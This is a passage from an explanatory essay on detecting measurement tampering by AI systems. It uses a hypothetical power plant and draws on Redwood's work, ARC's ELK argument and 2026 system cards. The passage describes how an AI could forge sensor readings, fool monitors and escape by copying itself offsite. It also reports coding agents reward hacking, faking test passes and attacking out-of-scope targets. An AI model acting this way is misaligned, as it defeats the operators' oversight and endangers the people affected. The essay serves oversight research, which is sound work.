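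Anthropic's coverage has been less even. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that monitoring did not cover all use of its agents, according to a commentary on ai.rud.is (2026). On one part of its systems, Anthropic monitored a sample of only 0.2%. The commentary adds that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred there. At that sampling rate, even a perfect monitor would, on average, catch its first bad case only after about 500 had occurred. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

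The same risk report revealed a larger gap in a different safeguard. Anthropic had classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. However accurate the classifiers were, they could not block anything in those exchanges. A power company that buys a monitor should therefore check which commands pass through it, and whether those include commands from contractors, test systems and emergency tools.

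These gaps come from failures to install checks properly, so a company can close them without new science. The premise that oversight reaches only a sample of actions therefore holds only for thorough human review. Automated checks can compare practically every action with what their developers built them to detect.

### What reading an action cannot settle

The simplest version of the cooling command is a poor argument for a tampering detector. The script stops the pumps and replays yesterday's sensor data, so a competent monitor can see that it is suspicious without forecasting anything. If the company had a good model read every command before it ran, the model would probably catch this one. The same is true of the vault programs, which only stand in for actions that people cannot judge by reading.

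Now suppose the AI submits an update to the plant's control program that changes 20,000 numerical settings. At one combination of electricity demand and outdoor temperature, the new settings stop the cooling pumps. At the same combination, they also cause a routine that normally fills gaps of a few seconds in the sensor data with earlier values to fill in hours instead. Each change has a plausible purpose, and the danger comes from how they interact. The result is the same as with the simple script, but neither an engineer nor a monitor is likely to discover it by reading the update.

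The AI's written reasoning might not help either. Reinforcement learning could have favoured these settings because they led to good readings, without the AI ever explaining why. In the transcript, the AI would then honestly describe trying to improve efficiency.

People can still learn a great deal about such an update by measuring what happens. They don't need to understand 20,000 settings to check whether coolant is flowing. Measurements therefore extend oversight to actions that nobody can judge by reading, unless the action also falsifies the measurements. Whether tampering detection has anything to add depends on both points:

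| Can a person or monitor judge the action by reading it? | Can people measure the result soon afterwards? | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | A command that openly disables a safety valve | A monitor or an engineer |
| No | Yes | The update with 20,000 settings | Predicted measurements and a tampering detector |
| No | No | A thirty-year investment plan | Neither is enough |

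Roger and colleagues designed their proposal for the case in the middle row. In that case, they could not solve the problem by hiring experts to label part of the untrusted set, because a sample would be just as hard to label as the whole.

It is unclear how many real actions belong in the middle row, and the value of the proposal depends heavily on that number. Better monitors will move some actions into the top row, because a model may be able to trace an interaction that an engineer cannot. But more capable policies will produce new actions that are harder to trace. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so there is little basis for predicting which change will be faster. A company can also influence how many actions fall in each row, for example by requiring its AI to submit small updates that a monitor can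 follow, but it would lose whatever efficiency the larger updates would have brought.

### Why not ask the model?

If an accurate predictor also represents internally that the update will stop the pumps, the company's cheapest check would be to ask it before each of the million actions, "Will the plant really be safe, or will the readings be false?"

The Redwood team objects that the model may report what people would believe instead of what is true. The argument comes from ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and it applies even if the model has no wish to deceive. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the plant and reward the answers that engineers judge correct. In cases the engineers understand, their belief matches the truth, so a model that reports either one gets full reward. With the update, the pumps will stop, but an engineer looking at the readings would believe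 that the plant was safe. A model that had learned to report human belief would answer "yes, it's safe", and its training would never have penalized it for reporting belief instead of truth.

Adding harder questions to the training could make matters worse, because engineers fooled by tampering will mark the true answer wrong and reward the false one. ARC called a model that reports the truth a "direct translator" and one that reports what people would conclude a "human simulator". It considered many training methods that might favour the translator, but for each it could describe a situation in which training would still produce the simulator.

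This argument is about what training can guarantee, and models may often answer such questions truthfully. The company should still ask, since an admission that the readings will be false is a good reason to hold a command back. A reassuring answer is much weaker evidence, because a human simulator would say the same thing about a dangerous update that a truthful model would say about a safe one.

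A tampering detector faces a similar ambiguity, because "the outcome occurred" and "all readings look good" fit the trusted set equally well. But its developers know exactly which wrong rule it might learn, and they have the readings for every example, including the untrusted ones. They can therefore look for something in the predictor's activations that agrees with the readings on trusted examples but differs from them elsewhere. To do the same against a human simulator, they would need to know what people would believe about every action, which would take the thorough human review that the company cannot afford. The method still depends on what the readings cover. If the company measures coolant flow at only one point, an update could keep that pipe full and leave the rest of the system dry, and there would be no tampering to detect.

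## Choosing measurements that an action would have to tamper with

A tampering detector can flag an action only if the action falsifies a measurement. The company therefore needs to choose readings so that a command that wrecks the plant would have to fake several of them to look good.

### What the readings have to do

When nobody tampers with the readings, they have to show whether the plant is running safely. If it is, they should all look good, and if it isn't, at least one should look bad. Roger and colleagues require the readings to be clearly reliable as long as the AI doesn't try to fake them, even if it could.

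Getting independent measurements takes more than buying more sensors. Suppose that during a real cooling failure each of four sensors wrongly reads normal 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, all four will read normal together in one failure out of 100 million. But if all four send their data through one recorder, and the recorder freezes on earlier normal readings 0.1% of the time, operators will see four normal readings in about one failure out of a thousand. The shared recorder also gives an AI a single place to tamper with all four.

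The company needs either several readings or one rich reading, such as video. A single yes-or-no reading is not enough, however reliable it is, because there is nothing else for it to conflict with. A faked green light would look exactly like a real one.

The readings should also overlap, so that faking some of them produces a conflict. Coolant temperature and fuel use constrain each other because the burning fuel heats the coolant, but coolant temperature and the number of staff on site do not. It also helps if the outcome itself causes every reading. A flow meter responds to the water, whereas a log entry of the command "pumps on" shows only that someone sent the command.

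Finally, the readings have to arrive in time. Roger and colleagues suggest that overseers will usually need to judge an action within about a week. When the company judges actions before they are taken, it uses forecasts instead of waiting for readings, but it still needs real readings from past actions to train the predictor. Readings can also come too early. A turbine may keep generating for some minutes after the cooling stops, so a meter reading taken one minute later would accurately show that it was still generating.

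### A set for the power plant

Suppose the plant burns gas, and the company chooses four kinds of reading that reach it by separate routes.

| Reading | Route to the company | What the cooling command would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity leaving the plant | The grid operator's own meter and network | Nothing at first; fake the plant's full output once the turbine stops |
| Coolant flow and temperature | The plant's control network | Replace the values at once |
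| Video of the pumps | A separate cable to a recorder that the AI cannot write to | Show pumps turning when they have stopped |
| Fuel use | The gas supplier's meter | Nothing at first, but the faked coolant values have to match it |

The heat from the fuel has to go somewhere, which ties most of these readings together:

heat from fuel = electricity + heat lost up the chimney + heat carried off by the coolant

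The last term is the coolant flow multiplied by its rise in temperature and by 4.2, the kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C. Suppose that yesterday the fuel released 1,000 megawatts of heat, of which 400 became electricity and 100 went up the chimney. The coolant carried off the other 500, enough to warm about 12 tonnes of water a second by 10 °C. Today demand is 10% higher, so the coolant should be carrying off 550 megawatts. A replay of yesterday's temperatures and flow accounts for only 500, and an engineer could find the missing 50 with a calculator.

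With these measurements, the original cooling script would fail even without a tampering detector. It replays the plant's own sensors but leaves the camera and the grid meter alone, so an accurate forecast would show stopped pumps and, soon afterwards, no electricity. To produce a fake positive, the AI would have to do three separate things, none of them impossible: calculate new coolant values from the live fuel data, forge video on a recorder it has no write access to, and interfere with another company's meter.

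The set of measurements also covers the AI that buys and resells electricity instead of generating it. That AI would have to fake the grid meter to make the plant look productive, and the plant would then appear to be sending out 400 megawatts without burning any gas.

Adding sensors also adds accidental conflicts. If each of the four readings is wrong once in 10,000 actions, because a lens ices over or a cable works loose, then about 400 of the plant's 1,000,000 yearly actions will have conflicting readings without any tampering. Conflicting readings are good evidence of tampering only when accidental conflicts are rare, so the company should pay for maintenance as well as more sensors.

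### Why failed tampering might leave evidence

Roger and colleagues hope that tampering is detectable mainly because it can fail in a recognizable way. When an AI honestly tries to run the plant and does it badly, all the readings tend to be bad together, whereas a failed attempt to fake four readings leaves some looking good and others not. Even if the AI tampers with every camera, its footage may look fake. Developers can use these failed attempts to train a detector that also recognizes successful tampering.

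As a simple model of when this should work, suppose the AI has stopped the pumps, all four readings would be bad without tampering, and the AI has the same chance of faking each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of faking each reading | All look good | Readings conflict | All look bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% | Almost never |
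| 90%, but one trick fakes all four | 90% | Never | 10% |

The more skilled an AI is at tampering, the less evidence it leaves. Training makes this worse, because rewarding an AI for good readings gives it a reason to stop producing conflicting ones. Roger and colleagues expect that a company might end up with many honest successes, many perfect fakes and very few botched attempts to learn from.

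The last row of the table describes a more basic problem. Roger and colleagues are more confident about tampering that consists of separate parts than about tampering that affects every measurement at once. A well-known example of the second kind in software is a program that quits early with the exit code for success, so the test system reports a pass. One line of code can fake the results of fifty tests this way. At the plant, the equivalent would be tampering with the software that draws every reading on the control-room screens. Having readings reach the company by separate routes therefore matters more than having many sensors.

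Another of the 2023 datasets has the structure the team wanted. It consists of stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In each story, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the company's transactions. In one story, the AI plans to forge the website, which requires a security certificate and a convincing email to the auditor, and then to fabricate a network of transactions. Each of these steps could fail while the others succeed, and an honest but unprofitable AI would leave no half-finished forgeries.

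The dataset of Python functions lacks this structure. A function with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so mixed results don't indicate tampering. The team judges that only the vault programs and the stories have failed attempts that leave strong evidence, and that those in the vault programs are less realistic.

Roger and colleagues aren't sure that the idea of "plausible" evidence is fully coherent, and they think some kinds of tampering may leave no trace in the measurements even when they fail. For example, if the AI tries to log in to the camera's recorder and gets the password wrong, the camera keeps working and the readings look the same as they would after an honest failure. The company could fix this gap by treating the recorder's list of rejected logins as another measurement, but only if it had thought of the gap beforehand.

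Outsiders could also tamper with the measurements. Suppose burglars try to disable the plant's camera and the AI stops them. Some evidence of tampering is likely, just as it would be if the AI had attacked the camera itself, so a detector that looks for such evidence may flag the AI for protecting the measurements. Roger and colleagues know of no way to separate the two cases, though they expect outside tampering to be irrelevant in most settings. That seems optimistic for a power plant, an obvious target for attack.

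They have a second, more tentative reason for hope, based on Christiano's question about whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Fuel use and coolant temperature agree in a healthy plant because the same heat affects both, whereas in a perfect forgery they agree because the AI calculated one from the other. A detector might find that difference inside the predictor even though the readings are flawless.

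### Tampering by real AI systems

Most of the real examples come from coding agents, because developers often judge their work by automated tests. METR's MALT dataset (October 2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents based on 21 models, working on 403 software and research tasks. The transcripts include 103 cases in which an agent tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task.

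One of those agents had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. It skipped the training and put a link to the reference model where the finished model should have been, noting that this guaranteed a minimal difference between the two. The script would have looked fast and its result accurate. This is close to measurement tampering as Roger and colleagues define it. Other cases fit that definition less closely, such as an agent that wrote its own training examples although the instructions forbade it.

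METR found the 103 cases by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, and warns that the frequencies in the dataset are weak evidence of how common cheating is. Dividing 103 by 10,919 would therefore not give the rate of cheating.

Developers' 2026 reports give rates, but each counts something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers both coding and computer-use tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, includes results on impossible coding problems, where any apparent success must be cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trap set in very hard hacking exercises, in which a model proves success by finding a secret string. OpenAI planted a second string inside the system that runs the test.

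| Model | Situation | Behaviour counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Coding tasks in training | Cheating that earned a reward | About 0.06% |
| Earlier Claude models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 | Coding tasks in training | Cheating that earned a reward | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | New computer-use tasks | Reward hacking, such as searching for answer files | About 15% |
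| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Cheating | 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Cheating | 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking exercises with a planted string | Substantial attack on the test system | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking exercises with a planted string | Substantial attack on the test system | 0% |

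Cheating rates vary so widely mainly because the situations differ. Cheating is common when an honest solution is very hard or impossible and a way to cheat is available. In ordinary coding tasks, rewarded cheating is rare, but attempts are more common. Anthropic's classifier flagged an attempt to get answers or hidden tests in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the coding tasks it compared, although whether an attempt is really bad often depends on the context. Based on these figures, rewarded cheating is rare in large part because many attempts failed or earned no reward.

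Anthropic also reports that some of its training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. Certain computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so the training rewarded guessing one. An audit concluded that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from future training runs until it could improve them. It had tested new environments for such flaws beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find them. A power company could make the same mistake, because this year's AI may be able to fake a set of readings that last year's could not. The company should therefore try to fake the set again with each new version.

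These cases show that an AI can learn to produce good readings without good outcomes even when nobody asks it to, and that developers can reduce this behavior. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes. Most involve one weak measurement, such as a single test suite or secret string, and many involve copied answers instead of false readings. None required an AI to forge readings from several independent sensors at once. The agents were also trying to complete the assigned task, and the damage was usually small. People or monitors noticed all of these cases, so they may not be representative of tampering that succeeds.

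Some evidence suggests that small cheats and larger ones are related. In one set of experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests, while a model penalized for cheating did not. Frequent petty tampering is therefore a warning sign, but the company can't use it to estimate how often an AI would attempt something like the cooling command.

A low rate of petty tampering is not very reassuring either. Astra made no attacks in OpenAI's trap, but OpenAI cautions that the model might not respect every boundary elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

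### How road tests exposed the Volkswagen emissions cheat

Independent measurement can reveal that a device passes its tests but fails in use, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their control software recognized an official emissions test and reduced the output of nitrogen oxides while the test lasted. *The Risks of Self-Auditing Systems* recounts that researchers from West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured emissions of up to 40 times the US limit. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, on a study meant to encourage European regulators to adopt the American testing programme. The affected models, from 2009 to 2015, included about 500,000 cars in the United States and another 2.4 million that Germany ordered recalled.

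Volkswagen's cheat differs from the cooling command in that the instruments were accurate. The cars did emit less during the official test, but the software had made the test conditions unrepresentative. Adding a second instrument in the same laboratory or repeating the test a hundred times would have given the same result. The road measurements exposed the problem because they covered normal driving.

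This is a reason for the power company to take readings after ordinary actions all year, not only during scheduled inspections, and to prefer instruments that the AI doesn't run. *The Risks of Self-Auditing Systems* gives an everyday example of a check that is less independent than it appears. People with diabetes can test a glucose meter with a control solution, but they read the result on the same meter.

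The emissions case is less encouraging about speed, because independent measurement exposed the cheat years after the first of these cars went on sale. Discovery was still useful, since the pollution came from a very large number of journeys and regulators could prevent future ones. With the cooling command, the first independent evidence of tampering would be the destruction of the plant, which would be too late to prevent the harm.

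### Outcomes that nobody can measure

One reader of the 2023 paper thought tampering was worth studying but doubted that anyone could build robust, overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks people will give to AI. If that is right, power plants are an unusually easy case, and the method has a narrow use.

Roger and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that their approach can cover only short-term, concrete outcomes that people clearly understand, and that some of these will be hard or expensive to measure well. They give AI safety research as an example of a poor fit. An AI might have strong intuitions about the problem that it cannot explain, while people might recognize good research only once someone has found a complete solution. If such an AI withheld its best ideas, its reports and experimental results could all still be accurate, so even a perfect tampering detector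 would have no tampering to find.

They reply that for many tasks it is enough to know the concrete, short-term outcomes that are easy to measure, since these reveal most kinds of low-stakes failure. This is convincing for the plant and for much routine work, but it doesn't establish how many important tasks resemble the plant.

The Redwood team has a better way to handle measurements that are impractical to make after every action. A measurement can be any observation that people could make, including a test they seldom run. If an engineer's full inspection of the pumps takes a day, the company cannot inspect them after each of a million actions. But it could do enough inspections to train a predictor, then forecast the result of an inspection for every action. This does not help with harms that appear after the period the forecast covers, or that people would fail to recognize even if they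 saw them.

For rare disasters, the most persuasive reply is that the company can use measurements only to check that no action does unacceptable harm, and judge the quality of the AI's research by other means, such as expert review. It is much easier to measure whether a laboratory's cooling works and its samples are still in the freezer than whether its theories are promising. The objection is therefore stronger against using tampering detection to train an AI researcher than against using it to stop one dangerous command. It still applies if the harm is in the research itself, such as a flawed safety design that looks sound until someone relies on it years later.

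Another reader asked what would happen if the AI affected things outside the plant, in an extreme case by seizing control far beyond it so that nobody could shut the AI down. The Redwood team replied that if this took many actions over a long period, the early ones should have measurable effects on the small part of the world that the AI could already influence. Their reply didn't cover an AI that escaped in only a few actions, which would be a high-stakes failure. That is a fair defence of a paper about low-stakes failures, but ahead-of-time oversight is supposed to handle the high-stakes ones.

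The AI could escape while every reading at the plant stayed good and accurate. If it copies itself to a server abroad, the original can go on generating electricity, and neither the grid meter nor the camera will register any change. The company would have to treat "the AI is still under our control" as a separate outcome with its own measurements. It could meter the data leaving the plant's network with equipment that the AI does not manage, and check the files and computers that run the model. If a copy of the AI takes up hundreds of gigabytes and the plant normally sends out two or three gigabytes a day, the AI would have to tamper with the traffic meter to hide a quick escape over that network, and the detector could look for that tampering. The AI could still get past the meter without tampering if it leaked a copy slowly within ordinary traffic or persuaded an employee to carry out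 a disk.

Once an escape has succeeded, useful readings may no longer exist. The Redwood team has noted that some forecasts make no sense in a high-stakes case, because dead people cannot observe anything. The company should therefore favour readings that change before the worst harm occurs, such as a rise in coolant temperature or the first few gigabytes of unexplained traffic.

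## Predicting the measurements before an action runs

Readings arrive only after a command has run, too late to stop it, so Roger and colleagues suggest giving the overseer a forecast of the readings instead. The company can get the forecast before the command runs, and an overly pessimistic forecast only causes a delay.

### Turning the policy into a predictor

The AI that runs the plant must already know something about what its commands do, or it could not choose good ones. The company can use that knowledge by copying the policy and training the copy to forecast readings:

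1. For each past action, the company records what the AI knew beforehand, the command itself, and whether each of the four readings was good over the following week.
2. It adds five small outputs to the copy, one for each reading and one for whether all four will be good. Each output is a probability.
3. It runs the past commands through the copy, compares the probabilities with the recorded readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
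4. It repeats the training as new actions come in, so that the forecasts keep up with new equipment and new versions of the policy.

Roger and colleagues trained their predictors in much the same way, but started from ordinary language models because their datasets had no policy. They also mention using a separate, smaller model, which would take less compute but might fail to interpret a command that the policy can. A predictor built from the policy should have all of the policy's knowledge, but the company then has to worry about the two colluding.

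The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. If the predictor gives a reading probability *p* of being good, its penalty is −log *p* when the reading is good and −log(1 − *p*) when it is bad. Suppose 98% of commands of a certain type lead to good readings, and the predictor cannot distinguish them from the other 2%. Its average penalty is then lowest at *p* = 0.98. A predictor that gave commands of this type too high a probability would have a higher average penalty, and training would correct it. So the forecasts are the AI's best guess on average, provided training works as intended. Roger and colleagues make an exception for an AI that interferes with its own training and keeps performing badly.

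A rare mistake hardly changes the predictor's average error. Suppose the predictor gives the cooling command a 99.999% chance of a good reading, and the reading is bad. The penalty is about 11.5 (using natural logarithms), which is large for one forecast but adds only 0.0000115 to the average over 1,000,000 actions. If 10,000 routine commands each have one reading that the predictor can only guess at, they add about 0.007, or 600 times as much. Training can therefore reduce the average error far more by improving routine forecasts than by fixing the one that matters most.

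*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the plant's AI compares 1,000 possible updates that would each save 1% of fuel, and its forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The update with the best forecast will appear to save about 4%. A search for updates with good predicted readings will likewise tend to find some whose forecasts are wrong.

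Roger and colleagues think it should be fine to train a policy on the AI's own forecasts, because an AI cannot exploit a difference between its best guess and reality. If it knew of the difference, its best guess would already account for it. That is a good reason not to worry about deliberate exploitation, but the error in the fuel example can arise without it, given only a large number of candidates. Further training on real results will correct such errors for actions that the plant repeats, but it comes too late for an action that destroys the plant the first time.

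### Three versions of the cooling command

The original script doesn't tamper with the camera or the grid meter, so an accurate forecast includes some readings that show a problem. The control system therefore doesn't need a tampering detector to hold the command back.

A more thorough script makes all four readings look good, so the predictor correctly forecasts four good readings. The command will run unless the detector detects that tampering would produce those readings.

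A third script changes nothing this week but schedules the pumps to stop in three months. If the predictor covers only the coming week, it correctly forecasts good readings, and those readings will be accurate, so neither the predictor nor the detector flags the script. The company could extend the forecast to three months, but it would then wait three months for each new training example, and distant forecasts are usually less accurate. An easier remedy is to count the control system's list of scheduled commands as another measurement. The script would then have to falsify the list, which the detector might detect.

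All three examples assume an accurate predictor. If it wrongly predicts that the pumps will keep running, it will forecast good, untampered readings for a command that would produce bad ones. The detector may then find no sign of tampering when it examines the predictor, and the command will run.

### Predicting the reviewer's verdict

A simple rule can judge the forecasts by holding back any command with a bad predicted reading. In a fuller review, an engineer might also study the predicted video, ask what an inspection of the pumps would find, and look into anything odd that the tampering detector reports. Doing this for a million actions would take too long, so Roger and colleagues suggest training the predictor to forecast what such a review would conclude, and using that forecast on every action.

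As an invented example of the possible savings, suppose a full review costs 5 dollars and a predicted verdict costs 1 cent.

| Plan for 1,000,000 actions | Yearly cost | Actions with a predicted verdict | Actions with a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | $5,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Review a random 1% | $50,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Predict every verdict; review a random 1% and the 10,000 worst-looking of the rest | $110,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

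The last plan costs about 2% as much as reviewing everything, and every action gets some check before it runs. The random reviews provide training data and show how often the predicted verdicts are right, but they provide few examples of dangerous commands. If 300 of the million actions are bad, a random 10,000 will contain about three. Reviewing the worst-looking commands should turn up more, and engineers can write dangerous commands for the reviewers to judge without running them.

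An accurate predictor of the reviewer's verdict will reproduce the reviewer's mistakes, so if forged readings would fool the reviewer, it will predict approval. The review therefore has to include a tampering detector before anyone trains a model to predict its verdicts. Making both prediction and detection reliable is hard, but Roger and colleagues conclude that together they could then prevent the high-stakes failures that people would have caught without tampering.

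There is some evidence that a small model can imitate a check that takes much more compute. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had large language models forecast the risks of a computer-using agent's actions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 of those forecasts in 36 GPU-hours. The small model kept the agent within its safety rules about as often as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did in the same role. But its training examples came from the benchmark used for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar situations.

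### How accurate forecasts have been

Roger and colleagues measured their predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random example with good readings higher than a random one with bad readings. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They report one figure for predicting single measurements and another for predicting whether all measurements will be good. Two tables in the paper appear to label these figures in opposite ways, so we give only the range here.

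| Dataset | Model | AUROC of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Codegen, 350 million parameters | 0.93–0.97 |
| Stories about a profit target | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91–0.92 |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75–0.84 |
| Python functions | Codegen, 2 billion | 0.77–0.80 |

In the text-properties dataset, a language model revises a passage according to a list of conditional instructions. The measurements are questions about the result, such as whether it refers to a film. The measurements for the Python functions were hard to predict, even though the predictor could read the tests in advance.

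An AUROC of 0.97 means that, on average, 3% of harmless actions look worse than a given bad one. At the plant, that would be 30,000 commands a year, or 230,000 with an AUROC of 0.77. Many plant commands are routine and should be easier to predict than programs that researchers wrote to be tricky. The models were also tiny by today's standards, so these figures are a poor guide to what a predictor could achieve now.

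By 2026, several research groups had built guards that predict the effects of an agent's actions before they run. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones. The guard by Chen and colleagues does it for agents that operate computers. Before each action, a language model describes what will happen next on the screen and how the action could affect the rest of the task, then lists any safety rules the action would break. For example, deleting log files may do no visible harm at first but make a later audit impossible. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to choose a different action.

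With this guard, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another. Much of that gain did not depend on forecasting, since a guard that judged only the current situation reached 93% and 92.9%. When guards labeled single steps as safe or unsafe, the forecasting guard was right 90.6% of the time and the best guard without forecasting was right 89.5% of the time. The forecasting guard also flagged 4.5% of safe steps. At that rate, it would flag about 45,000 harmless commands a year at the plant.

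A later study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. They tested four models as agents, with and without a gate that blocked actions based on forecasts. Some tasks were digital, such as publishing reports and making reservations under rules about data and tools, and others were household tasks in a simulated home.

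| Agent | Safety score on digital tasks, without → with the gate | Completion score on digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

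The gate made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, but only one did better on the home tasks. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from good forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts for the Qwen agent, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done presumably has fewer chances to break a rule, so a power company should not judge its predictor by the number of accidents alone.

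Making the forecasts optional worked worse. The agents requested a forecast in at most 47% of the digital tasks and 16% of the household ones, and their safety scores on the digital tasks changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead without checking further. The plant's control system should therefore require a forecast for every command and still run all other checks when the forecast is favorable.

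Zhao and colleagues also scored forecasts from seven models against recorded tasks. Models with high accuracy often failed to notice the risky actions, which is easy when such actions are rare. If one in a million commands at the plant was dangerous, a predictor that called every command safe would be right 99.9999% of the time. Several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action. One model built specifically to simulate an agent's surroundings did comparatively well.

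The gate was also expensive. It multiplied the text that the models processed by about 6.3 on digital tasks and 3.2 on household tasks, partly because agents had to revise blocked actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that looking ahead with a large language model can cost a lot per action. The predictors that Roger and colleagues trained should cost less, since they read the input once and output a few probabilities instead of writing out a forecast. Whether the cost would fall to a cent depends on how much the predictor has to read.

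This evidence applies only indirectly to the cooling command. The 2026 guards mostly forecast whether an action would break a written rule, while the plant's predictor has to forecast particular readings. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the agent was not malicious, although outsiders might try to mislead it.

### Missing data on catastrophic and blocked actions

The most serious weakness is that no past command has destroyed the plant, so its records contain no catastrophes and the predictor has to extrapolate from commands that did much less harm. A million correct forecasts of ordinary commands are weak evidence that it can correctly forecast the measurements after a catastrophic one.

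In 2023, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters in a version of the vault dataset. The AUROC of the forecasts fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that the model was mostly learning patterns from the training programs and making little use of what it already knew about Python. A predictor like that would have little basis for a forecast if the cooling command fitted no pattern in the plant's records. However, the team's detectors did about as well on kinds of action left out of training, but the same researchers had written both sets of actions in the same style.

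The predictor may not need to have seen a catastrophe if it can forecast an early sign of one. Engineers stop individual pumps for maintenance, so the records show what happens to coolant flow when a pump stops. To block the original script, the predictor has to recognize that the pumps will stop, but it doesn't have to know how the equipment would fail an hour later. This works less well for the update with 20,000 settings, because it is hard to tell from them that the pumps will stop.

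Blocking actions creates a second gap in the data. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts bad readings whenever a command lowers coolant flow below 40%, although half of those commands are harmless. The control system blocks them all, so the new training data contains no readings that could correct the mistake. Retraining and testing the predictor only on actions that ran can make it look better than it is, because the test leaves out the commands with the worst predicted readings.

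The company can recover some of this information by having engineers examine blocked commands, run the ones they are confident are safe, and record the readings. To get readings for dangerous commands, it needs a simulator or a separate test installation where a failure would do little damage. Roger and colleagues similarly suggest training a version of the AI that has an incentive to tamper, and letting it generate examples of tampering in a safer environment.

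A simulator shows only the consequences its builders modeled. If it models water and heat but leaves out the software that fills gaps in the sensor data, it will show the 20,000 settings stopping the pumps and the coolant readings turning bad. At the real plant, that software would keep the readings good. The predictor would therefore learn to forecast bad readings when it should forecast good ones, and the detector would get no example of the tampering. The company would do better to connect the simulator to a copy of the real control software, including the routines that process and display the readings.

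Testing each action separately in a simulator isn't enough if the danger builds up over several actions. Zhao and colleagues replaced the Qwen agent's forecasts with the results of running each action in an isolated copy of its environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the tasks. At the plant, one command might disable the backup pumps while the main pumps are running, and another might stop the main pumps a day later. A simulation of the first command could accurately predict four good readings, so the company would also have to simulate what the AI is likely to do next.

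## Training a detector to tell real success from faked success

Even if the company accurately predicts four good readings, it needs a detector to tell whether they will be real or forged. It has to train this detector without any confirmed examples of successful forgeries.

### The learning problem

In Roger and colleagues' setup, an input *x* describes the AI's actions and the situation in which it takes them. Each input comes with several yes-or-no measurements, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ, each of which is 1 if the reading looks good and 0 if it looks bad. The true outcome *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not.

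On the trusted set, *T*, every measurement equals *y*. On the untrusted set, *U*, the developers do not know *y*, and the measurements can look good when the outcome did not occur, though they rarely look bad when it did. The detector should give real positives higher scores than fake positives.

The developers cannot rely on experts to label fakes in the untrusted set, because a capable AI might fool the experts too. They could write fakes themselves, but it may be too hard to build one and still understand the situation well enough to be sure of the outcome. Roger and colleagues suggest collecting examples of partial tampering, which is easier. An engineer who could never forge all four of the plant's readings at once could probably forge one.

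### Why ordinary training learns the wrong rule

Let *a* be 1 if all the measurements look good and 0 otherwise. The predictor outputs *M*₀(*x*), its probability that *a* is 1, and *M*ᵢ(*x*), its probability that measurement *i* looks good. CE is the cross-entropy penalty from the previous section.

The simplest method is to fine-tune a language model, meaning to train it further, on the trusted set alone. The developers minimize

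average over *T* of CE(*M*₀(*x*), *a*)

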